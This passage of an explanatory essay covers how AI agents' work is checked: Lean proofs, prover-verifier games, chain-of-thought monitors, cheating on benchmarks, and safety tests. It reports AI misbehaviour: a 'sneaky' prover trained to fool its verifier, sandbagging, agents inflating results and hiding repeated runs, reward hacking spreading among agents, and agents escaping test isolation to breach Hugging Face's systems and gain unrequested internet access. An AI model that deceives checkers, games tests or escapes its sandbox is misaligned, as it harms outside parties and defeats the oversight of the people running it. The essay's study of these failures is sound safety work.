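Checking also makes the agents more capable. Anthropic thinks writing Lean helps its model prove new results, because the model can test its ideas along the way. Lean probably helps large teams of agents too. In the second Fermat run, the lead agent assigned about 750 others to the hardest part, which they split into 2,418 smaller tasks. Lean let each agent rely on the others' finished results. Without it, dividing the work so finely would have been reckless, because one unnoticed error could have spoiled the whole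 proof.

Some results would be of little use without such a check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the day after the announcement. By contrast, when Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

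### What people still have to read

Like the proof about Meijer's file-deleting agent, a proof that passes Lean's kernel may prove the wrong statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, therefore treats translating a statement and translating its proof as separate tasks.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that OpenAI later withdrew three papers over a sign error and that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence, because around 55% of the papers had no code and chance alone would give this result about one time in six. A passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the same post covers 290 results that came with code. In around 38 of them, the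 code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about one time in eight.

Even experts can disagree about whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the formal version with the problem and were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that, under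 the official description of the prize problem, this kind of existence proof doesn't count unless it also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle this dispute because it is about which problem the proof solves.

Fermat's Last Theorem did not have this difficulty, because its statement fits on one line. A separate program confirmed that the agents' version of the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. So how much people have to read depends on how complicated the statement is, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

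The software around the kernel can also be faulty. The security company Trail of Bits found that one of Lean's text functions gave two different results for the same input, depending on how Lean ran it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows how this contradiction let a few meaningless lines pass as a proof of the theorem. Lean's developers fixed the fault completely within five days. Anyone who used Lean to list the false proof's assumptions would have seen one beyond the three standard axioms, which are the only ones Anthropic's proof uses.

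Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial College project, made a further check on Anthropic's proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and then he read the roughly 100 lines it found. He concluded that the agents were extremely unlikely to have cheated.

But people who want to build on a proof need to know more than that it is correct. Mathlib's maintainers don't accept reviews by AI, and they already have around 3,000 proposed additions open. None of the 13 million lines can enter the library as they are. People still have to do the work of understanding a proof, even though agents have made it easy to confirm that the theorem is true.

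### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Most of an email agent's tasks can't be stated as exactly as Fermat's Last Theorem. Software can check whether a payment went to an approved account, but if the agent says that a supplier has overcharged the user, someone has to follow its argument to check the claim. An agent trained only to get the right answer may become worse at giving arguments that others can follow.

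In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics. As the model became more accurate, its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually they became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The OpenAI researchers then trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The prover has two roles, set by its prompt. The helpful prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, while the misleading prover, which the paper calls "sneaky", tries to convince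 it with wrong ones.

Each round of the game has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier, through reinforcement learning.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. They then start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

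The misleading prover is there to expose the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier trained only on unintentional mistakes might learn to accept anything neatly laid out. The goal is for the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong one, however well the misleading prover disguises it (soundness).

The rewards suggest one reason why the prover might lose accuracy. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the helpful prover gets V′ for a correct solution and −V′ for a wrong one. If V′ is zero or negative, it gets −1 whether or not the solution is correct. Here is an invented batch with an average score of 1.0:

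| The helpful prover's solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to follow | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0 | −1.0 | −1 |

A correct solution that is hard to follow gets a lower reward than a wrong one that looks convincing. These rewards discourage the prover from using methods that the verifier can't follow, even when they work. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier then didn't become steadily harder to fool.

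With the original rewards, the misleading prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover got only about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained for correctness alone, so the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points.

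The method also depends on the size of the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment. When it was as large as the prover, the prover did well on the problems but its solutions were hard to follow. Training may also make the misleading prover's errors harder for people to spot, as a pilot study found, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws. Since one model plays both the helpful and the misleading prover, anyone who deployed it would be deploying a model that had practised deceiving its verifier.

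### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model might avoid the legibility tax by keeping its own reasoning separate from the proof it shows the verifier. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested a version of this idea that divides the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and is penalized if it changes the answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator must still keep it but gets no reward for making it convincing. The translator also has a misleading role, in which it sees the correct answer so that it can argue for a different one.

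Kim and Lee tested accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared, but that follows almost directly from the design. A translator that copied the solver's solution word for word would lose no accuracy, but it would make nothing easier to check. There is little evidence that the translations are easier to follow. They became shorter and more structured, and the misleading translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

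They also prove that a perfect outcome of the game is one in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution. But the proof allows the verifier to be any function, including one that has every correct answer built in. A real verifier is useful because it is weaker than the solver, and the theorem doesn't show how well such a verifier can do.

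The size of the tax in the last row is also doubtful. The single prover lost about 35 points, compared with 20 in the 2024 experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it could not reason before writing its proof, which could account for much of the loss. Their models were also small and old, with Llama-2-7b as both solver and translator. The experiment makes it plausible that agents can explain their answers without becoming less accurate, but it doesn't show that the explanations would help anyone check a modern agent.

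A translation is also not reliable evidence of how the solver reached its answer. Suppose the email agent pays an invoice because of a hidden instruction, and a translator then writes a sound argument that the supplier is genuine. The user could check the argument and find no fault, but would not learn that the agent obeys hidden instructions.

### Reading the reasoning itself

To detect that kind of problem, developers can have a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. OpenAI calls reasoning monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict something of interest about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations of three types:

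- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect that the change influenced the model.
- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can establish in some other way, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

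In an intervention test on the email agent, researchers could add the line "The manager has approved this" to some doubtful invoices. If the agent pays 20% of doubtful invoices without the line and 70% with it, the line has a large effect. The agent's reasoning is monitorable in this respect if the monitor can tell by reading it when the line made the difference.

The reasoning doesn't have to include every step. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the calculation if it can fill in that step. The email agent need not explain that £84 is below a £200 limit, but it should mention that it relied on the manager's supposed approval.

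OpenAI's main measure is called g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, who also use it, calculate it as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

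The score doesn't show how much work a monitor makes for people. Suppose the email agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 10 are improper:

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | g-mean² | Improper payments caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 9 | 999 |
| B | 82% | 99% | 0.81 | about 8 | about 100 |

Both monitors have the same score, but a bank using A would have to review ten times as many proper payments to catch roughly one more improper one. When misbehaviour is rare, most of the work of monitoring may be investigating false alarms.

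Rare misbehaviour also makes monitorability harder to measure. Guan and colleagues run each intervention problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and estimate the effect from the difference. At first they kept every problem with a positive estimate. But when a change has no effect, the estimate will still be positive about half the time by chance, and there is no influence for the monitor to find. They now use 60% of the runs to select problems with a clear effect and the other 40% to measure monitorability.

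The correction changed one of OpenAI's own results. During a large training run, the model largely stopped sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in the tests. Under the original method, the monitorability of sandbagging had seemed to fall over the run. With the corrected method, the later stages had too few usable cases for OpenAI to report a score.

### Two meanings of the monitorability tax

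OpenAI found that monitors did much better in almost every setting when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. But monitors still did poorly in some cases, and did very poorly on a test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

OpenAI trained a series of models to see how monitorability depends on model size, using about 100 times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. It tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. In general, a small model that reasoned for longer could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for every word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

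The small model needs more computing power to do the same work, and OpenAI calls this cost a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for lost capability. These invented figures for the email agent show how the two are related:

| Model | Computing cost per job | Bills paid correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 1p | 90% |
| Small, long reasoning | 3p | 90% |
| Large, longer reasoning | 3p | 92% |

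If the user would have chosen the first option, the small model costs 2p more per job and is just as capable. If the user was willing to spend 3p anyway, the small model costs nothing extra, but the share of bills it pays correctly is two percentage points lower. Because the monitorability tax depends on the alternative it is measured against, a developer who reports one should name that alternative.

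OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model didn't fit the general pattern. OpenAI also measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, and ignored the extra time that longer reasoning takes. An extra minute hardly matters when an agent is handling an electricity bill, but it could make the agent useless for answering the telephone.

Another option is to ask the model follow-up questions after it has finished, such as whether a hint affected its answer. This may take less computing power, because the questions are needed only when someone wants a closer look. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned briefly. The new reasoning gave the monitor more information than the answers alone, which suggests that the models disclosed less to the user than they did in their reasoning.

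Researchers have also used "monitorability tax" to mean the performance developers give up by not training a model's reasoning directly. Xiong and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor can make the reasoning less informative. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning.

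This may give Kim and Lee's division of work another advantage. A developer could train the translator to write clear explanations for the user while leaving the solver's reasoning as it is for the monitor to read. The developer couldn't do this with a single prover whose only reasoning is the text it shows the verifier.

### Are more capable models easier to monitor?

If monitorability improved with capability, developers could expect the tax to shrink by itself. Earlier studies gave some support for this, finding that models often became easier to monitor early in training on tasks with checkable answers. Xiong and colleagues tested this "free gift" by training two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, coding, science and following instructions.

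They describe monitorability as "orthogonal" to capability, though their results show an inconsistent relationship more than a lack of one. As the DeepSeek model improved at mathematics, its reasoning there became easier to monitor, but in other subjects the relationship was often negative. For Qwen3-4B, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. Science training made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on coding questions.

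The choice of training material mattered more. The table gives the highest average g-mean² that each model reached:

| Training material | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Everything together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Everything else first, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following tasks helped both models, whether the researchers mixed them into training or saved them for the end. The models in the last row trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. The extra steps probably don't explain the whole gain, since most of the improvement in the other runs came in the first 300 steps. Training on instruction following alone did not steadily raise general capability, so developers would need to add it to their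 usual training, at some extra cost.

It is less certain that the reasoning became a better guide to how the models decide. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, and they did not find that the models' answers depended more on the written reasoning. Most of their tests put a hint in the prompt, so a model that attends more to its prompt may simply mention the hint more often. An email agent with the same training might report the manager's supposed approval more reliably but still leave out a motive that didn't come from the prompt.

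For larger models, the evidence is mildly encouraging. OpenAI examined two of its biggest reinforcement learning runs in 2025 and found that monitorability rose early on and then changed little, but warned that much longer training could still reduce it. In April 2026, the company released most of its test data, added results for models up to GPT-5.4 to its published safety reports, and promised to include the tests in future reports. Those results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, and the findings of Xiong and colleagues give no reason to assume that a more capable model will be as easy to monitor as its predecessor.

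## Can evaluation keep up with what agents can do?

A bank can monitor an agent only once it is at work, so it has to rely on evaluation to decide whether to let the agent start. Evaluation is easiest when a program can do the scoring, as with computer code or proofs in Lean. Agents have also improved fastest on these tasks, largely because developers can use the same score to train them.

### Scores that also train

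Suppose a developer writes a program that marks solutions to coding problems by running them. The developer can use it to rank agents or to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. A finished agent can also use the program to choose among its own attempts. If the agent solves a problem in 5% of attempts on average, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the program will pick out the success. Without the program, the user has to work out which of the 20 answers, if any, is right.

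According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, the clearest successes in AI research combine a model that proposes ideas with an automatic checker. FunSearch, for instance, has produced new results in mathematics by running the programs that its language model writes and keeping those that score well. ChemCrow's developers had no such checker for their chemistry agent. When they used GPT-4 to judge its own work, it could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

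Because agents make so many attempts, a small fault in the marking program can do a lot of damage. Suppose that it accepts every correct solution and, by mistake, 1% of the wrong ones:

| Share of all attempts that are correct | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

On the hardest problems, most of the attempts that the developer rewards would be wrong, so a marking program that works well on easy problems may need replacing when agents move on to harder ones.

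Real tests can have serious faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. A broken task may reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones, so this figure isn't comparable with the 1% above. But OpenAI warns that such flaws can misrepresent what a model can do and distort the case for its safety.

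Agents can also spoil a sound test by cheating. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated. METR wanted to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

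| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, without a usable score, that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research work.

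### Work that no program can mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easy-to-verify tasks.

Kapoor, Narayanan and others tried the second kind in what they call shadow evaluations. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them, and those researchers reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

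The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could read the literature, set up their computers and run hundreds of experiments. They were much worse at deciding which ideas were worth the time, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. AI reviewing tools pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction.

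Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, had spent months on a rival approach, and had co-authored the study. A single round of tests also can't confirm Kapoor and colleagues' belief that the gap is growing. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could confirm it.

If agents speed up only the work that is easy to verify, open-ended work will limit the pace of AI research. Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on work that is easy to verify, and agents make that half 100 times faster. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project takes 50.5 days in total, which is only about twice as fast.

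*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a related experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and left out improvements that didn't come from a real advance. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

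Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, though their written reasoning indicated that this would inflate their scores. If a method has no effect and chance alone moves each run's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above the average, which can be mistaken for a discovery. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the models' methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind those methods. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the models meant to deceive or were confused, but in either case people had to check everything.

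This task had a numerical score, so having a score isn't all that separates checkable work from open-ended work. Each score required a training run, which limited how many ideas an agent could try, and the score didn't measure whether an idea was new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the paper in training, got the best result by partly rebuilding the paper's method, and its write-up didn't mention the source. Its result still fell short of the original.

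A reader can detect lucky runs only with a record of all the runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* looked for such records in 24 systems that carry out research. Of these, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with execution records or the seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had reported any check that their ideas were new. Nine of the systems fed their results back into further work without human help, but only one of these had outside validation within that loop, and it predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and a second assessor agreed less often with the ratings for novelty than with those for published material. The survey concludes that capability and verifiability "have to be assessed together", which means measuring two of the three goals jointly.

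AI itself may close some of this gap. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI checkers find errors in papers that evaluate government policies. The best checkers found about 30% of the errors 18 months earlier, about 83% by February 2026 and 99% by July. The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error each and doesn't count false alarms, which the researchers measured with an older model.

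If checkers this good work in other fields, developers could use them to score, and so train, agents on work that no ordinary program can grade. But an agent trained to satisfy a checker may learn to fool it, as Kirchner and colleagues found with provers. Judging research also takes more than finding errors. In the shadow evaluations, reviewers found the agents' errors, but the agents still couldn't tell which questions were worth pursuing.

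### Do safety tests measure safety?

A score for safety is harder to define than one for code. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe a "capability-trust gap" because the best-known agent benchmarks measure what agents accomplish and leave out matters such as resistance to attack. Researchers have quickly written separate safety tests; *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* counts two for agents in 2023 and 40 by early 2026. *Safetywashing* found that some safety tests largely track capability. Those that don't may still fail to measure what their names suggest.

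If the benchmarks all measured one thing called safety, they would rank models in roughly the same order. The researchers checked this by running 12 models on four of them and calculating Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings. For m tests and n models, it is

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every test gives the same order and 0 if all the models have the same total. Four unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.25.

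The result was 0.10, equivalent to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of tests. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time (p = 0.94), so there is no evidence that the tests agree. A bank that picked the safest model on one test would have no reason to expect it to do well on another.

The tests may still be sound. They covered three kinds of risk: carrying out harmful requests, obeying hidden commands, and breaking rules to reach a goal. Models' rankings on Gray Swan's tracker also depended on the hazard. The models may also have been so close on some tests that their order was due to chance. Comparing several tests of the same risk would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, anyone reporting a safety score should state which risk it covers.

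Most benchmarks also test for outside threats, such as attackers, more than for faults within the agent. One such fault appears only in long jobs. When an agent's history grows too long, its software may replace the history with a summary, which may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The researchers cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after this happened. An email agent could pass every ten-minute test but exceed its spending limit in the third week because a summary left the limit out.

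Some tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, without having it act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises these tests and counts MACHIAVELLI and ETHICS, two of the tests in *Safetywashing*, among them. Anyone who draws conclusions about an agent from such answers has to assume that a model behaves the same way when it is part of an agent, and that its behaviour in a few situations carries over to others.

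They concentrate on the first assumption and give four reasons to doubt it:

- **Inputs:** a questionnaire states the important facts in a few lines, while an agent has to find them in a mass of other material.
- **Outputs:** a questionnaire usually offers a few answers, while an agent can use its tools in any way they allow.
- **Interactions:** an agent's actions change its surroundings, which then affect what it does next.
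- **Internal processing:** the software around the model organises its planning and memory, which may lead it to different decisions.

In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developers will replace it tomorrow, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would instead come across one cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would ask it a question or suggest that it copy itself. Similarly, a model might answer correctly that it wouldn't pay an invoice with a changed account number, and then fail to notice the change among 40 emails.

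Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open. METR's earlier work on cheating gives them some support, because the models it studied disavowed cheating when asked but cheated anyway. A direct test would be to give the same models both the questionnaire and the matching task and compare the results.

They argue that training has the same weakness, since good answers to training questions may not carry over to an agent's work. Anthropic's Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older versions of Claude. Training a model directly on cases like those in a safety test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A fraud-detection test could go wrong in the same way if an agent learned to recognise the forged invoices that its writers tend to invent.

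Other training worked better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic view, because training on words changed how models behaved in situations unlike the training material.

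A developer who looked only at the original test could not have told the good training from the bad, because both raised the score. Developers will want to train on any safety score that is automatic and convenient, but training on it makes it a poorer test. They therefore need to keep some tests out of training altogether, and to replace those tests once they start using the results to choose between models.

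### Testing agents one at a time

Most tests give one agent one task, but developers increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, on whether agents learn from each other to cheat. Vaid preregistered the experiments, publishing the plan in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a discovery.

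Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An ordinary test runs an agent alone, with no neighbours, so it would measure something like the 2%. Even a very low rate matters in a large team. If 256 agents each cheated independently at the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, 0.8%, the chance of at least one cheating would be 1 − 0.992²⁵⁶, or about 87%, though on average only about two would cheat. But if agents copy what they see others do, the average for separate agents is a poor guide to how the team will behave.

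The 94% figure applies to agents that had just watched a cheat succeed, so it isn't a forecast for teams in general. A company could also limit what its agents see of each other's work, but this would restrict useful collaboration too. Anthropic's agents, for example, were able to divide up the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because they shared results.

### When the test itself is dangerous

To find out whether an agent can do something dangerous, evaluators have to let it try. A bank that wants to know whether its email agent could empty an account can use play money, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. Using a real account holding £50 would make the test more realistic while limiting the bank's loss to that amount. The damage from hacking tests is harder to limit, because an agent that gets out of the test can reach other people's systems.

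In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. According to its technical report, the company ran the tests in an isolated environment and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

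OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's system while looking for the answers to a capability test. The Tribune's *OpenAI, Hugging Face tighten safeguards after AI model exploits vulnerabilities* reports OpenAI's view that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI had told them to attempt advanced attacks, but not to attack Hugging Face.

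The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. It said none of its customers' data was affected.

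There were earlier signs. According to OpenAI's report, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and agents caused an outage in the company's internal systems in early July. During the incident, agents shared technical information and coordinated without human direction, which testing one agent at a time would not have revealed.

The evaluation also failed to measure the skill that OpenAI set out to test, because an agent that steals the answers hasn't shown that it can solve the problems. The steps the agents took to get the answers were strong evidence of a different skill, and of a willingness to use it that nobody had intended to measure. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies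 when tasks were hard, and called it the most severe such case the company had identified.

Some of the conflict between a realistic test and a safe one was avoidable. To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to turn off safeguards that make it refuse or that block its actions. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't lower the score unless staff stop the run. OpenAI's report concludes that the guardrails in the company's products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company could have kept that detection running and switched off only the blocking.

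OpenAI has since promised changes of this kind. Avcioglu lists stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. The technical report also describes plans for regular automated security testing, more monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and earlier work on alignment during training. Independent layers of protection matter because an agent that is good at hacking may be able to defeat any one of them.

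Other evaluators have had similar trouble. Metz describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos in which a researcher urged an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. It did both, and also gained broad access to the internet, which the researcher hadn't asked for. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026, during an outside company's alignment evaluation. Agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but didn't reach private data. That test was meant to measure how agents behave, so the danger isn't confined to tests of hacking.

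Better isolation reduces the risk to outsiders, but it also removes the real websites, companies and people that an agent would meet in use. Evaluators can build imitations at some expense, though a capable agent may recognise them. If evaluators connect the agent to the real internet, they learn more about what it would do there, but they expose other people to part of the risk.

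## Do mathematical results show that the three goals are incompatible?

The conflicts described so far come from experiments on particular agents, so a better design might remove them. A mathematical proof could show that no design can. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 offer such proofs and conclude that an AI system people trust can't reason as well as they do, that nobody can certify a general AI system as permanently safe, and that statistical filters can't keep a self-improving system safe. Most of these results rule out only perfection, so an email agent that can't score 100% on all three goals might still score 99.9% on each.

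### A program that its checker cannot certify

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that it is accurate. Their assumption may rest on proofs or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
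- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts arguments that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing made in the 1930s. Take a system, A, that reads computer programs and answers "always finishes", "doesn't always finish" or "don't know". Assume for now that A always gives an answer, and gives the same one each time. Now write a program, G, that does the following:

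1. Ask A whether G always finishes.
2. If A answers "always finishes", run for ever.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

If A answered "always finishes", G would run forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, which means that G always finishes. "Doesn't always finish" would also be wrong, so A can only answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts A can conclude by this reasoning that G always finishes. They have solved a problem that A can't solve, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

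The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never answer. Here the new program takes as input another program and a record of A's working. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying the other program, the new program runs that program on the same input and returns something different. If a genuine record ended with A certifying the new program itself, the new program would have to return something different from what it returns, so no such record can exist.

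The same argument applies to harm. Suppose a bank uses A to check that payment programs are harmless before they run, and someone submits a program that runs A on its own code. The program empties the account if A classifies it as harmless and does nothing otherwise. An accurate A can't approve this program, even though the program never does anything as long as A is accurate.

### What the theorem rules out

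Sacrificing trust or accuracy would gain nothing in the case of G, although an incompatibility theorem seems to call for a sacrifice. If people stop trusting A, it still can't certify G, and they lose the premise of their own proof. If A becomes less cautious and certifies G anyway, G runs forever and A is wrong. By contrast, developers who install CaMeL give up some completed tasks and get protection in return. The bank also loses nothing when A rejects the prankster's program, because nobody needs it.

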